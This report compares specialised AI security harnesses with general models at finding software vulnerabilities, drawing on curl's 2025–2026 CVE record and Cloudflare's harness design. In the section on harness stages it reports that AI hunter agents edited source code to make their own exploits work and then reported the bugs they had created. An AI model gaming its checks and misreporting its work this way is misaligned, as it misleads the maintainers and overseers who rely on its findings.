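# Specialised security harnesses and general models at finding software vulnerabilities: the evidence and how to compare them fairly

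## What is a security harness, and what is it compared with?

A software vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker do something the program's developers did not intend, such as reading private data, taking over a machine or knocking a service offline. People have long searched for these flaws by reading code, by static analysis (using software to scan source code for suspicious patterns without running it) and by fuzzing (running a program on huge numbers of malformed inputs and watching for crashes). Since 2024, they have also used large language models. A model such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT can read source code, suggest where a flaw might be and, if it has the tools, run the program to check.

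The harness is the software that supplies those tools. It selects the code given to the model, runs the commands the model requests, and sorts the answers. Some harnesses are built for ordinary programming and others only for security work. In 2026, both kinds found real flaws in well-known software. Some of their makers credited the model for these results, while others credited the system around it.

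### Vulnerabilities, findings and two kinds of error

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability as one or more weaknesses that someone can exploit to harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a product. The program is an international effort to catalogue vulnerabilities, and it gives each one it catalogues a public identifier, called a CVE. It authorises many organisations to assign these identifiers, often for software they make themselves. One of these organisations is the curl project, which makes a free program and library for transferring data over the internet, so curl's maintainers decide which curl flaws get a CVE.

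A project's maintainers have a good deal of discretion over which reports count as vulnerabilities. Under curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, a security team accepts or rejects each report and grades the accepted ones LOW, MEDIUM, HIGH or CRITICAL. The policy also lists problems that do not count, including small memory leaks, flaws in experimental features that are off by default, and trouble that arises only when an application uses the library in an undocumented way. It also excludes most crashes that a malicious server can cause, because such a server can do comparable harm just by stalling. In *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025), Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, writes that the team dismisses some reports, moves others to the public bug tracker as plain bugs, and accepts a small fraction as vulnerabilities. Reaching a verdict can take several people anywhere from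 hours to days. This sorting is called triage, and it is needed whatever tool produced the report.

A finding is one claimed flaw, before anyone else has judged it. Precision is the share of a tool's findings that are correct, and recall is the share of the flaws present that the tool finds. If a program contains 20 flaws and a tool reports 40 findings, of which 10 are correct and distinct, its precision is 10/40, or 25%, and its recall is 10/20, or 50%. A second tool that reports 5 findings, 4 of them correct and distinct, has a precision of 80% and a recall of 20%. The first tool finds more flaws but also produces 30 false alarms that somebody must dismiss. A company with a large security team might prefer the first tool, but a volunteer maintainer probably would not. If two of the first tool's ten correct findings described the same flaw, its precision would stay at 25%, but its recall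 would drop to 9/20, or 45%, because recall counts each flaw only once.

The example works only because it assumes a total of 20 flaws, and nobody knows how many flaws a real program contains. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of the published evidence on language models in vulnerability research, therefore grades systems by precision, because a maintainer or an independent reviewer can check every result a system delivers, while the flaws it missed remain unknown. *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026), from the network company Cloudflare, also declines to state a miss rate and calls any recall figure for a real codebase speculative. Cloudflare's engineers instead watch whether repeated runs still find new bugs, which they do. Field results therefore come as raw counts or as precision, and a tool can score high on either while missing most of the flaws in a program.

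### From a bare model to a staffed service

A language model cannot search a codebase by itself. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains that a model takes in text and puts out text, with no memory between calls and no loop. It can write a request to open a file or run a test, but other software has to carry out the request and return the result. Someone who pastes a function into a chat window does a harness's work by hand, by choosing the function and deciding what to do with the reply.

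Anthropic's glossary for Claude Code, its programming tool, describes Claude Code as the harness and Claude as the model inside it. *Harness Engineering* (2026) expresses the same idea as an equation, agent = model + harness, and credits a series of articles by Trivedy of the software company LangChain with spreading it. "Scaffold" is also used, and some authors reserve it for what developers assemble before a run, such as instructions and tool descriptions. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) rejects this distinction, arguing that the running system keeps rebuilding those contents. In the security literature, the two words mostly refer to the same layer.

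Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, offers a stricter test. A system counts as an agent harness only if it

- runs a loop of reasoning, action and observation,
- gives the model tools to perceive and change its surroundings,
- manages what enters and leaves the model's context window (the limited amount of text it can work with at once), and
- has at least one control that does not depend on the model's obedience.

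Macedo's definition excludes a single model call and a fixed sequence of calls. It also excludes an evaluation harness, the software that runs a model on a benchmark and scores its answers, because it acts after the work is done. The definition is useful for classifying products but too narrow for comparing results, since it leaves out a script that feeds files to a model one after another, which still affects what the model finds.

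The set-ups in use form a rough ladder, from almost no harness to a great deal of it.

| Set-up | What chooses the code | What the model can do | What checks the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call on a snippet | A person, beforehand | Read the snippet and reply once | A person |
| A loop over files | A script | Reply once for each file | A person, or a further call |
| A general coding agent | The model, from a short request | Read files, run commands, try again | Mostly the same model in the same session |
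| A specialised security harness | A planning stage | Pursue one narrow task with tools | Separate agents, tests and ordinary code |
| A vendor's service | The vendor's harness, within limits the customer sets | The same | The same, and then the vendor's staff |

The simplest setup appears in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, in which Fort tested small, cheap models in April 2026 on flaws that Anthropic had just publicised. Fort's company, AISLE, runs an AI system that finds and patches flaws in open-source software. In the detection tests, each model received one isolated function that a person had already picked out, and replied once, without tools. Fort then asked follow-up questions about how an attacker could exploit the flaws, again without tools. Fort states that these were narrow probes and did not test whether a model could search a whole repository.

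The top rung is a more recent, invitation-only service that applies Cloudflare's internal harness, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Cyber as the model, to customers' code. Sanderson, Crisp and colleagues describe it in *Introducing context-aware vulnerability discovery and remediation with Cloudflare Managed Defense*, and SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare taps OpenAI's cyber models to find and block code flaws* (2026) dates its launch to 3 September. The service adds information that no code-reading tool has about which routes of an application are live, how much traffic they carry and whether anyone has been probing them. Cloudflare employees validate the output before a customer sees it. The service's measured precision would therefore reflect the model, the harness, the traffic data and the employees' review together.

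A claim that a harness beats a model, or the reverse, can compare any two of these rungs. Showing a small model the right function is a different test from having a large model search an operating system, even when both describe the same bug. The curl vulnerabilities credited to AISLE and to Anthropic's Mythos were likewise found by whole systems, each with its own model, harness and staff. Lbath and colleagues address this by rating the model and harness together, never the model alone. If a company runs a public model inside a private harness, they rate the combination as only as accessible as the harness.

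### Why Cloudflare stopped relying on a general coding agent

Cloudflare, which started on the third rung, has published the fullest argument for the fourth. It had early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a general model that Anthropic released to selected partners in April 2026, and used it on more than fifty of its own repositories. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the security team had first tried, the year before, pointing an ordinary coding agent at a repository and asking for vulnerabilities, which produced findings but did not cover the code.

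Cloudflare gives two reasons. The first is that coding agents suit one focused stream of work, such as building a feature, in which the agent reads a lot of source code and pursues one hypothesis at a time, whereas vulnerability research consists of thousands of small, separate questions. Cloudflare estimates that one session on a repository of a hundred thousand lines usefully covers perhaps a tenth of a percent of the places an attacker might reach. The context window then fills and the tool compresses its history, which may discard earlier discoveries. The second reason is throughput, because a single stream does only one thing at a time. Cloudflare still found a coding agent suitable for a researcher who already has a lead and wants a second opinion.

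Cloudflare thought subagents, the helpers that a coding agent can launch for itself, were a good start, but it wanted hundreds of investigations that outlast a single run, do not share a context window, and can be resumed and compared later. It had already tried an intermediate step, a "skill", which is a set of written instructions that a general coding agent loads and follows. The skill was about 450 lines long and took the agent through a seven-phase audit in one session. A single run found only about half of the bugs that several runs found together, and these tended to be the simpler ones. Runs filled their context after about an hour, a crash meant starting over, and the agent was confined to one repository, so it could not see how other programs used the code. Cloudflare then turned each phase into a separate agent backed by a database, and within about six weeks the resulting system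 could scan 128 repositories.

Cloudflare reported four lessons from the work. A narrow question about one function gives better findings than a request to search everything. A second agent whose job is to disagree removes more noise than an instruction to be careful. Models do better when asked separately whether code is buggy and whether an attacker can reach it. Many small parallel tasks, with duplicates removed afterwards, give better coverage than one agent told to be exhaustive.

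These are an experienced user's observations. Cloudflare publishes no trial in which the coding agent and the harness had the same model, code and spending, and the tenth of a percent is a rough guess. The company also began selling a service built on the harness a few months later. Its argument is strongest against using a single coding-agent session, and much weaker against running a thousand sessions, each on a different file, which is close to what Anthropic did.

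### The stages of a harness

Published harnesses use different terminology but share most of their stages. Cloudflare's harness has eight stages, and its findings then go to a separate validation system that also receives findings from another harness.

**Choosing targets.** This stage turns a repository into a queue of narrow tasks. At Cloudflare, three agents read the code in parallel and write a document on its structure, its entry points and the boundaries between trusted and untrusted parts. Each task then pairs an area of the code with one class of attack. About ten classes are built in, and the agents can add others to suit the repository. *Needles at Scale* (2026) studies target selection across millions of functions in Windows as a separate problem and calls it a binding constraint on the search. Its pipeline ranks functions but does not find bugs, and whether its shortlist improves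 on an uninformed search is still unknown. If the plan omits an area, no later check will reveal a flaw there. Cloudflare therefore keeps a grid of areas against attack classes and issues new tasks for thinly covered cells, partly because its models drift toward the kinds of attack that have already worked.

**Detection.** Each agent takes one task and outputs a candidate finding that states who the attacker is and which boundary the flaw crosses. Cloudflare typically runs about fifty of these "hunter" agents at once. It reports that letting them compile and run code in a sandbox improved quality the most, while a static analyser that its engineers had worked to connect went unused for a month. The usual failure is over-reporting, because a model asked for bugs will report some whether or not the code has any. Cloudflare still tunes its hunters to over-report, because small flaws can combine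 into serious ones. Agents have also edited the source code to make their own exploit work, then reported the bug they had created. A service error can cut a hunt short and make the code look clean, so the harness flags any hunt that ends with no findings and runs it again.

The **disproof** stage takes a candidate finding and returns a verdict. Ordinary code first confirms that the files named in the finding exist and that the proposed test and patch are well formed. Then an independent agent, which has a different prompt and cannot file findings of its own, rereads the code and tries to disprove the claim. The later validation system repeats this check with a different model. Cloudflare says the share of findings rejected at the first validation fell from 40% to 11%, and credits better background information from the planning stage. The fall is hard for outsiders to interpret, because a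 more lenient validator would also lower the figure. A validator can also reject real flaws, which a precision figure does not measure. Not every model can do this job, since most of those that Fort tried on a corrected function still called it vulnerable.

The **reachability** stage checks whether an attacker can reach a confirmed defect. For a flaw in a shared library, it uses an index of which programs call which functions to check whether outside input to each program can reach the flaw. If it can, the harness opens new hunting tasks in that program. Cloudflare considers this the most important stage. The result depends on the accuracy of the index, and the method works better for a company that can see all of its own programs than for an outsider examining a public library whose users are unknown. The curl maintainers decide such cases by whether the flaw arises under documented use.

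An oracle is an automatic check that a flaw is real. It takes a program and an input proposed to trigger the flaw, and reports whether it did. The best known is AddressSanitizer, a tool that stops a program when it touches memory it should not. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic used AddressSanitizer on bugs found by an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, and sent 112 of them to the developers of Firefox, and that all 112 proved genuine. Cloudflare's harness instead requires a test that demonstrates the flaw on the unedited code, and treats any finding without one as fake.

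A crash detector used as an oracle misses many flaws, such as a missing permission check, because they cause no memory error. It can also flag a reproducible crash that is not a vulnerability, as curl's policy on crashes shows. The choice of oracle may also explain an apparent conflict between Cloudflare's and Anthropic's results. Cloudflare saw more false positives in languages such as C and C++, where programmers manage memory directly, while Anthropic concentrated on memory bugs in those languages and reported almost no false positives. Anthropic's figure covers only bugs that had already passed the crash check, whereas Cloudflare may have counted false positives earlier in the process.

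**Removal of duplicates.** Many parallel agents will report the same flaw many times, so this stage merges their findings into one record per root cause. Using a model to compare every pair of findings soon becomes too expensive, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of findings. Cloudflare uses ordinary code to shortlist likely matches, and an agent decides among them. The stage can mistakenly merge two distinct flaws or count one flaw twice, and either error changes a tool's score. The CVE Program's rule of thumb is to count flaws separately if they can be fixed independently. If one memory error happens only because of another, the two count as a single vulnerability.

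**Report and patch.** The remaining findings are sent out in a structured report with a test and a proposed fix. In Cloudflare's May 2026 account, an agent wrote the report, but by June a simple script did. When the company let a model write its own patches, a few fixed the bug but broke something else. Its current system requires a test that fails before the patch and passes after it, and a person must approve every change. Lbath and colleagues point out that a patch can still pass every test without removing the cause of the bug. They consider the repair stages the least measured part of the field.

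Figures that Cloudflare published in June give an idea of how much the later stages remove. The discovery harness produced 20,799 raw candidates, and about 12,057 of them (58%) survived its own validation. Findings from the other harness raised the pool to 13,841. The system then set aside 5,442 as duplicates and 1,154 as low-risk or filed against the wrong repository, which left 7,245 for engineering teams to act on. Two teams with identical hunters could therefore report 20,799 findings or about 12,057, depending on whether they counted before or after validation. Neither the 58% nor any other ratio here is precision in the sense used above, because models and automatic tests made most of these judgements and Cloudflare does not give the share that its engineers later confirmed.

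### Anthropic's simpler set-up for Mythos Preview

The method Anthropic described when it announced Mythos Preview is much shorter. Carlini and colleagues put the target program and its source code in a container, an isolated environment with no internet connection. There they run Claude Code with Mythos Preview and give it a one-paragraph prompt that essentially asks it to find a security vulnerability. The agent reads the code, identifies a possible vulnerability, runs the program to test for it, and ends with either a bug report or a statement that it found nothing.

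The setup also runs copies of the agent in parallel, each focusing on a different file so that they do not all find the same bug. Claude first rates the files from 1 to 5 by how likely they are to hold interesting bugs, and the agents start with the highest-scoring files. A file of constants gets a 1 and a file that parses raw data from the internet gets a 5. When the agents have finished, a final Mythos Preview agent receives each report and judges whether the bug is real and interesting, which removes valid but trivial problems.

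Compared with Cloudflare's stages, this setup is a general coding agent with a target-selection stage before it, a crash oracle for memory bugs, and a filter after it. Unlike Cloudflare's validation system, it has no second model to judge the first, and the published description includes no tracing across repositories. Repeated runs make up for some of what is missing. The search of the OpenBSD operating system took about a thousand runs and cost under $20,000 in total. Anthropic also hired professional security contractors to validate each report before sending it to maintainers. The contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating on 89% of the 198 reports they reviewed.

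The best-known results for a "general model" therefore came from a set-up somewhere between the third and fourth rungs, with a piece of the fifth added. Fort argues that this set-up is very close to what AISLE and others had already built, and so Anthropic's results support the importance of the system as much as that of the model. Fort describes the parts fairly, but that does not establish how much each part contributes, because such a simple set-up might equally be evidence that a strong enough model needs little around it. Carlini and colleagues had used the same scaffold in their earlier searches with other models, and they attribute what was new in the results to Mythos Preview.

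### Other ways of dividing the work

Fort divides the job into four parts, and possibly a fifth. The first is broad scanning, in which a system works through possibly hundreds of thousands of files to decide which functions deserve a look. The next three are detection (seeing what is wrong in the right code), triage and verification, and writing a patch. The possible fifth is exploit construction, or turning the flaw into a working attack. Fort argues that these parts depend on model strength to very different degrees, and that a system's output also depends on the model's price and speed and the expertise built into the harness. On this view, a cheap model that looks everywhere might outdo an expensive one that has to guess where to look. AISLE has a commercial interest in this conclusion, and Fort's experiments mainly cover detection and reasoning about exploits, not scanning, where the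 harness would matter most.

Lbath and colleagues divide the work differently, into discovering a flaw, validating it, patching it and validating the patch. They chose these tasks because each result can be checked as right or wrong. The choice of targets cannot be checked this way, so they do not score it separately and treat it only as a mark of the highest level of autonomy. Fort's first stage is therefore the least measured, although both AISLE and Cloudflare treat it as central.

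Semgrep's *Comparing Open-Source AI Code Security Harnesses* (2026) sorts the harnesses that companies have released as open source into three categories. Semgrep sells a static analyser that some of these harnesses use. In the first category, a model tries to make a program crash, and the crash serves as the oracle. The example is Anthropic's defending-code-harness, which looks for memory bugs in C and C++. These tools give firm evidence about a narrow range of flaws. The second category consists of skills for a general coding agent, including collections from the security consultancy Trail of Bits and from Google, and the skill Cloudflare started with. A skill relies on the host agent for its model and sandbox, so it sits halfway between the third and fourth rungs. In the third category, a conventional static analyser or a simple pattern search proposes suspicious places in the code, and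 a model investigates them. Cisco, Visa and the web company Vercel have each released a harness of this kind.

Almost all the tools in the third category separate discovery from validation, and many give the two jobs to different models. According to Semgrep, the tools from Cisco, Visa and Vercel reason about code without running it, while defending-code-harness and a community project called raptor can compile and run programs to confirm a suspected vulnerability. A finding from Cisco's tool is a static match that a model has triaged, one from Visa's is a candidate that has passed the pipeline's own checks, and one from defending-code-harness is a reproducible crash, so the number of findings from each tool can't be compared directly. CVEs in a single project such as curl are easier to compare, because the same maintainers judge every report, whichever tool it came from.

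## What have AI tools found in curl, and when?

Curl is a hard target because its maintainers have for years run fuzzers, static analysers and the strictest compiler warnings on its roughly 176,000 lines of C. From August 2025 they also received reports from AI tools, including Google's Big Sleep, AISLE's system, Anthropic's Mythos model and its later OSS Scanner service, OpenAI's Codex Security, and ZeroPath, a commercial code analyser.

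The table lists the main batches by date. Most figures come from Daniel Stenberg and curl's own records. AISLE supplied the counts of its own CVEs in each release.

| Reported | Tool | Model and operator | Sent to curl | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Big Sleep | Google's team; model not named | 1 report | 1 CVE |
| Autumn 2025 | ZeroPath | Joshua Rogers, an outside researcher; model not named | About 400 possible issues | About 50 bug fixes from the first list; CVEs not stated |
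| Autumn 2025 | AISLE | AISLE; model not named | 29 valid findings, by AISLE's count | 5 CVEs |
| 6 May 2026 | Mythos | An unnamed third party | 5 claimed vulnerabilities | 1 CVE, LOW |
| By June 2026 | AISLE | AISLE; model not named | Total not stated | 6 CVEs: 5 LOW, 1 MEDIUM |
| By 24 August 2026 | Mythos, ZeroPath, Codex Security | Operators and settings not stated | Nothing new | None |
| 24–27 August 2026 | AISLE | AISLE; model not named | 29 reports | 6 CVEs, all LOW |
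| 15 September 2026 | OSS Scanner | Luna Tong at Anthropic; model not named | 1 report | 1 CVE, HIGH |
| By October 2026 | AISLE | AISLE; model not named | Total not stated, plus 160 ordinary bugs | 18 CVEs, none HIGH |
| 5 November 2026 | OSS Scanner | Anthropic; model not named | 45 claimed vulnerabilities | 5, all LOW |

### The first reports, autumn 2025

On 11 August 2025, Google's Big Sleep team reported a flaw in curl that became CVE-2025-9086. Stenberg's *A new breed of analyzers* (2025) calls this the first report to curl that seems to have used AI to accurately describe a real security problem. Stenberg could not tell how much of the work people had done.

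In mid-September Joshua Rogers, a researcher new to the project, reported a flaw in curl's support for Kerberos authentication over FTP. The flaw was real but got no CVE, because the feature was already broken for other reasons and no attacker could reach the flaw. The maintainers removed the feature. Rogers then sent a list of more than 200 possible problems, found mostly with ZeroPath. On 23 September, while the maintainers were working through the list, Stanislav Fort of AISLE reported another flaw, which they confirmed as a vulnerability.

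The first ZeroPath list led to about 50 bug fixes. Some of the other items were false positives, and many were minor points that the maintainers disagreed with or did not think worth changing. Rogers then sent lists of 47 and 158 issues, and Fort sent two lists totalling around 20. Stenberg thought the tools reported so many issues partly because they read source code without building it. Curl can be compiled in very many configurations, with different encryption libraries and for different operating systems, and a conventional analyser analyses only the configuration it is given. The AI tools could therefore examine code that hardly any other analyser had checked.

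AISLE later reported that it had made 29 valid findings in the autumn, comprising 24 code changes and five CVEs. The number 29 also appears in August 2026, but for an unrelated batch of reports.

### The Mythos scan, May 2026

Anthropic offered Mythos to open-source projects through the Linux Foundation. Stenberg signed a contract for access but did not receive it, and after some weeks accepted another person's offer to run the scan and send the results. That person already had access, and Stenberg deliberately does not name them in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026). The results reached the project on 6 May and covered 178,000 lines of code in curl's two main source directories.

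Mythos searched curl's code after the project had fixed many bugs found by other AI tools. Stenberg estimated that AISLE, ZeroPath and Codex Security had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes over the previous eight to ten months, and probably a dozen or more CVEs.

The full Mythos report, which Stenberg made public on 2 July, describes the scan as hand-driven. Subagents read files in parallel, and the main session then rechecked every candidate against the source code before recording it. The operator used no automated static analyser. Much of the scan was a file-by-file review of curl's protocols, authentication methods and encryption back ends, and many of these passes found nothing. A second phase grouped the 188 CVEs that curl had published by then by recurring type of mistake, and looked for new instances of each type. Several of the findings came from this phase. The set-up is therefore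 closer to a general coding agent directed by a person than to Cloudflare's staged pipeline. It also differs from the file-by-file search with a crash detector that Anthropic had described a month earlier.

The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Curl's security team spent several hours on them and accepted one, graded LOW. Three were false positives because curl's documentation already covers the shortcomings they described, and the team classed the fifth as an ordinary bug. The scan found no memory-safety vulnerabilities. It also reported bugs that it did not class as vulnerabilities, about twenty in all, and Stenberg thought these were well explained, with barely any false positives.

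Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos had been mostly marketing. He saw no evidence that "this setup" found more, or more advanced, problems than earlier tools had, but noted that those tools had had easier bugs to find and that curl is only one codebase. AISLE later wrote in a customer story that the curl project used Mythos in June, but according to Stenberg, someone outside the project ran the scan in May.

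### Eighteen CVEs in June

Curl 8.21.0 came out on 24 June with 18 new CVEs, a record for one release at the time. The security team graded 14 of them LOW and four MEDIUM. The flaw from the Mythos scan was due to be published in this release.

AISLE (2026) claimed six of the 18 and named them. Five were rated LOW severity, and the sixth, a memory error in curl's handling of a login protocol, was rated MEDIUM. One of the LOW flaws let a program keep using an existing connection after changing the client certificate meant to identify the program. It had been in curl since version 7.7, released in March 2001, and AISLE says it is the oldest curl vulnerability anyone has reported. Several of the six affect only programs that use curl's library, not the command-line tool.

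AISLE says the AI company with the next-highest count had three CVEs in the release, and that researchers using Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had one each. Together with AISLE's six, that accounts for 11 of the 18. AISLE does not name the finders of the other seven in its post, and some of them may also have used AI. Stenberg had written in May that security researchers were using AI extensively. AISLE says his post on Mythos set off the wave of research behind the record.

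### "Mythos: 0, Aisle: 29"

On 24 August, nine days before the next release, Stenberg posted on the social network Mastodon that only three CVEs were pending. He wrote that Mythos "can't find any more", that Codex Security showed an empty list, and that ZeroPath had nothing further. *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) reproduces the posts and says that AISLE then ran its system on curl. The next day Stenberg posted the score "Mythos: 0 Aisle: 29".

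The 29 were reports that the security team had not yet finished reviewing. Six of them, about a fifth, became CVEs, all graded LOW. These CVEs concerned areas such as cookies, certificate checks and connection reuse, often only in particular configurations. According to AISLE, one of the other 23 reports was a false positive and the rest were valid minor bugs.

Fort says that AISLE reported three of the six flaws on 24 August, two on 26 August and one on 27 August, so half of them came after Stenberg had posted the score. AISLE may have sent a list of 29 first and filed some of the formal reports later. If it didn't, the six CVEs did not all come from the 29.

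Curl 8.22.0 followed on 2 September. Stenberg's security advisories for curl 8.22.0 (2026) list ten CVEs, nine in curl itself and one in wcurl, a companion tool. curl's *CVEs* table, which leaves out the wcurl flaw, lists eight of the nine as LOW severity and one as MEDIUM. The MEDIUM flaw, in which curl could reuse a connection that belonged to a different user, is not among the six that AISLE claims.

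Fort summarises the result as "six to zero" and presents it as support for AISLE's view that the system matters more than the model. He points out that Stenberg had published the empty results before AISLE ran its search, so nobody could have adjusted the baseline afterwards. This strengthens the comparison, but the posts do not say who ran Mythos in August, with what instructions or for how long. Mythos had also searched the code at least once before, so its zero means only that it found nothing new. Two of the three tools with nothing to report, ZeroPath and Codex Security, are themselves security products.

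### The October release and its one HIGH flaw

The next release cycle was even busier. On 15 September, Luna Tong at Anthropic found the most serious curl flaw in years using the company's new OSS Scanner, which scans important open-source projects. The curl security team confirmed it within hours, according to *A UAF turned RCE* (Stenberg, 2026). The flaw, CVE-2026-92392, is a memory error in uploads over HTTP/2, a common web protocol. A malicious server could in principle use it to run its own code on the computer doing the upload. The team graded it HIGH rather than CRITICAL because an attack would succeed only under many conditions and would most likely cause a crash instead. Curl had published only two other HIGH flaws since 2021, according to *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026).

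Stenberg says only that the discovery "presumably" involved Anthropic's AI models. Nobody has said which model the scanner used, so CVE-2026-92392 can't be assumed to be a Mythos result. The discovery does show that an empty list of findings can be weak evidence that code has no flaws. Three weeks earlier, Mythos, ZeroPath and Codex Security had all found nothing new. The flaw was probably already there, because the fixes for this release also went into three older branches of curl, as Stenberg noted in the *Daniel's week* newsletter of 9 October 2026.

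The maintainers shortened the release cycle from eight weeks to six to get the fix out. *Daniel's week* for 18 September 2026 reported 20 pending CVEs. There were 22 a week later and 24 by 9 October. The project published all 24 with curl 8.23.0 on 14 October. Stenberg's *curl 8.23.0* (2026) puts curl's all-time total at 239, which matches the earlier figures of 188 before June, then 18, 9 and 24 in three releases. Those three releases, all within four months, account for more than a fifth of the total.

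AISLE claims 18 of the 24 CVEs in the October release. Anthropic's scanner found the most serious flaw, the only one rated HIGH, which is not among AISLE's 18.

AISLE had also sent the maintainers a separate list of 160 issues. *Daniel's week* for 25 September 2026 stresses that these were not vulnerabilities, though most were genuine bugs, and says the team was choosing which ones to fix and was in no hurry. AISLE's customer story describes the 160 as valid security and performance bugs and says all have been fixed. The same newsletter says that Joshua Rogers, who had sent the ZeroPath lists a year earlier, now worked at AISLE and was the fourth most frequent author of changes to curl in 2026.

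### How AISLE reaches 35

On the day of the October release, curl also published the report from its fifth external audit, which AISLE carried out. In *A curl audit by Aisle*, Stenberg (2026) says that AISLE's engineers and their AI tools had found 35 published curl vulnerabilities over about a year, more than any other group or individual.

The total adds up:

| Published | AISLE's CVEs | All curl CVEs in the release |
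|---|---|---|
| From the autumn 2025 reports | 5 | Not one release |
| 8.21.0, 24 June 2026 | 6 | 18 |
| 8.22.0, 2 September 2026 | 6 | 9, plus 1 in wcurl |
| 8.23.0, 14 October 2026 | 18 | 24 |
| **Total** | **35** | |

AISLE accounted for 30 of the 51 CVEs (59%) in the three 2026 releases. Dividing its 35 by curl's 239 without first checking the lists would be wrong, because one of AISLE's 2025 findings was in wcurl, and curl's numbered table did not count the wcurl flaw published in September. Readers can check the credits in curl's vulnerability data, which names the finders. For example, one entry credits Rogers at "Aisle Research" with finding a flaw that could expose login details in a web address.

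The number 24 has two meanings in accounts of October. The October release contained 24 CVEs from all finders, of which AISLE claims 18. In the title of a post that Stenberg links to, AISLE credits a single one of its audits with 24 CVEs, 18 of them published that day. The audit's other six are probably the six from September, since 6 + 18 = 24 and AISLE's total of 35 is too small to include six more published flaws. They could instead have been flaws still awaiting publication.

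It is also unclear when the audit began. AISLE's customer story says that Stenberg asked for the audit because of AISLE's earlier results, including those from August, and credits the audit with the 18 October CVEs. In *Daniel's week* for 16 October 2026, Stenberg describes the audit report as covering AISLE's work over the past year. The rate of discovery would be much higher if the search took a few weeks than if it took about a year. In November the AI company Cohere bought AISLE, which now operates as Cohere Cyber.

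### OSS Scanner's 45 reports in November

Two days after the October release, the maintainers had already confirmed five more vulnerabilities. The following week, about ten new reports arrived each day, according to *Daniel's week* for 24 October 2026, and the number of confirmed vulnerabilities reached 13.

In response, the project changed its reporting policy on 26 October, as described in Stenberg's *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026). Researchers now file LOW and MEDIUM problems as public issues, and only HIGH and CRITICAL ones stay private. Stenberg wrote that the key maintainers were overloaded and that the flood of reports was the only reason for the change. Over the last few years, the team had been able to quickly rate more than 90% of submissions below HIGH. The change also lets outsiders follow how the team judges most reports.

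The HIGH flaw had persuaded Stenberg that OSS Scanner was worth joining, and another maintainer, Max Dymond, enrolled curl at the end of October. On 5 November an automated email arrived announcing 45 vulnerabilities. Anthropic's analysis had graded one MEDIUM and 44 LOW. The package also contained 23 findings labelled as ordinary bugs, which the maintainers had not yet analysed when Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, published their first verdicts on the 45:

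| Verdict | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability, graded LOW | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

The five accepted reports include the one that Anthropic had graded MEDIUM. The completely wrong report had the problem backwards, and following its advice would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about. Of the 45 reports, 41 identified a real problem of some kind. The scanner's main fault was to call ordinary bugs vulnerabilities. Ordinary bugs made up 80% of its reports, compared with about 43% of the vulnerability reports that curl received earlier in 2026. Some of the difference arose because curl had begun to raise its threshold for rating a bug as a LOW-severity vulnerability.

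Many of the reports came with a test that reproduced the problem and a suggested patch. A few patches were almost exactly what curl needed, but more often a maintainer had to work through a long report and write the fix. Eleven of the bugs were still open on 18 November. Stenberg noted that AI tools tend to find problems that no user has run into, and said curl might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed this trivial.

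The next batch of curl CVEs is due to be published on 9 December. *Daniel's week* for 14 November 2026 counted 18 confirmed flaws awaiting that release, drawn from reports that included more than 50 public ones since the change of policy. Curl had published 45 CVEs in 2026 by mid-September and 24 more in October, so those 18 would bring the year's total to 87. In late May, the maintainers had thought the total might reach 55.

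## What can the curl counts show about which tool is better?

By October 2026, AISLE had found 35 published curl vulnerabilities, while the one Mythos scan that curl's maintainers described in detail had found one. AISLE treats this gap as evidence that the system around a model matters more than the model. The counts are good evidence that AISLE found real flaws that other tools had missed, but much weaker evidence that its harness was why it found them.

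### AISLE's case

Most tests of AI on security work use planted or old flaws, and a model may have seen the answers in training. Fort points out that the August search didn't have this problem. AISLE examined code curl was about to release, looking for flaws nobody had reported. The other tools' empty results were already public, and curl's security team decided which reports were vulnerabilities. The team had no stake in AISLE's score and had to write another advisory for every flaw it accepted.

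The code was also hard to search. In *Daniel's week* for 17 October 2025, when the maintainers had just worked through 809 possible issues from ZeroPath and AISLE, Stenberg already reported that returns were diminishing and that most of the easy fixes were probably done. In August 2026, the number of CVEs awaiting release rose from three to ten in four days, and six of the ten were AISLE's. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable releases of the Linux kernel, replied to Stenberg that he was seeing the same pattern there, but he gave no figures.

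AISLE found at least six real flaws that the other tools had not reported, and this remains true despite the objections below. It may be the most useful result for a maintainer, because it means running AISLE after Mythos was worthwhile. Fort goes further and counts the result as support for AISLE's "System over Model" thesis.

### Does the result show that a harness beats a model?

Neither the August comparison nor the later one with Anthropic's OSS Scanner included a model without a harness. In August, AISLE beat two other security products, Codex Security and ZeroPath, and a Mythos set-up that nobody has described. If specialised harnesses were generally better than general models, Codex Security and ZeroPath should have done better than Mythos in August, but none of the three found anything new.

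The model and the harness also changed together. Measuring a harness's effect requires running the same model in two harnesses, and no pair of curl results does this. AISLE has not said which model it used on curl. In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort says only that its discoveries use "widely available or open-source-derived models", which could mean anything from a small free model to a leading commercial one. Fort also thinks Mythos is almost certainly much more powerful in general. If AISLE did use a weaker model, its harness, staff and spending together must have more than made up the difference. That would support AISLE's thesis, but it would not show how much the harness contributed.

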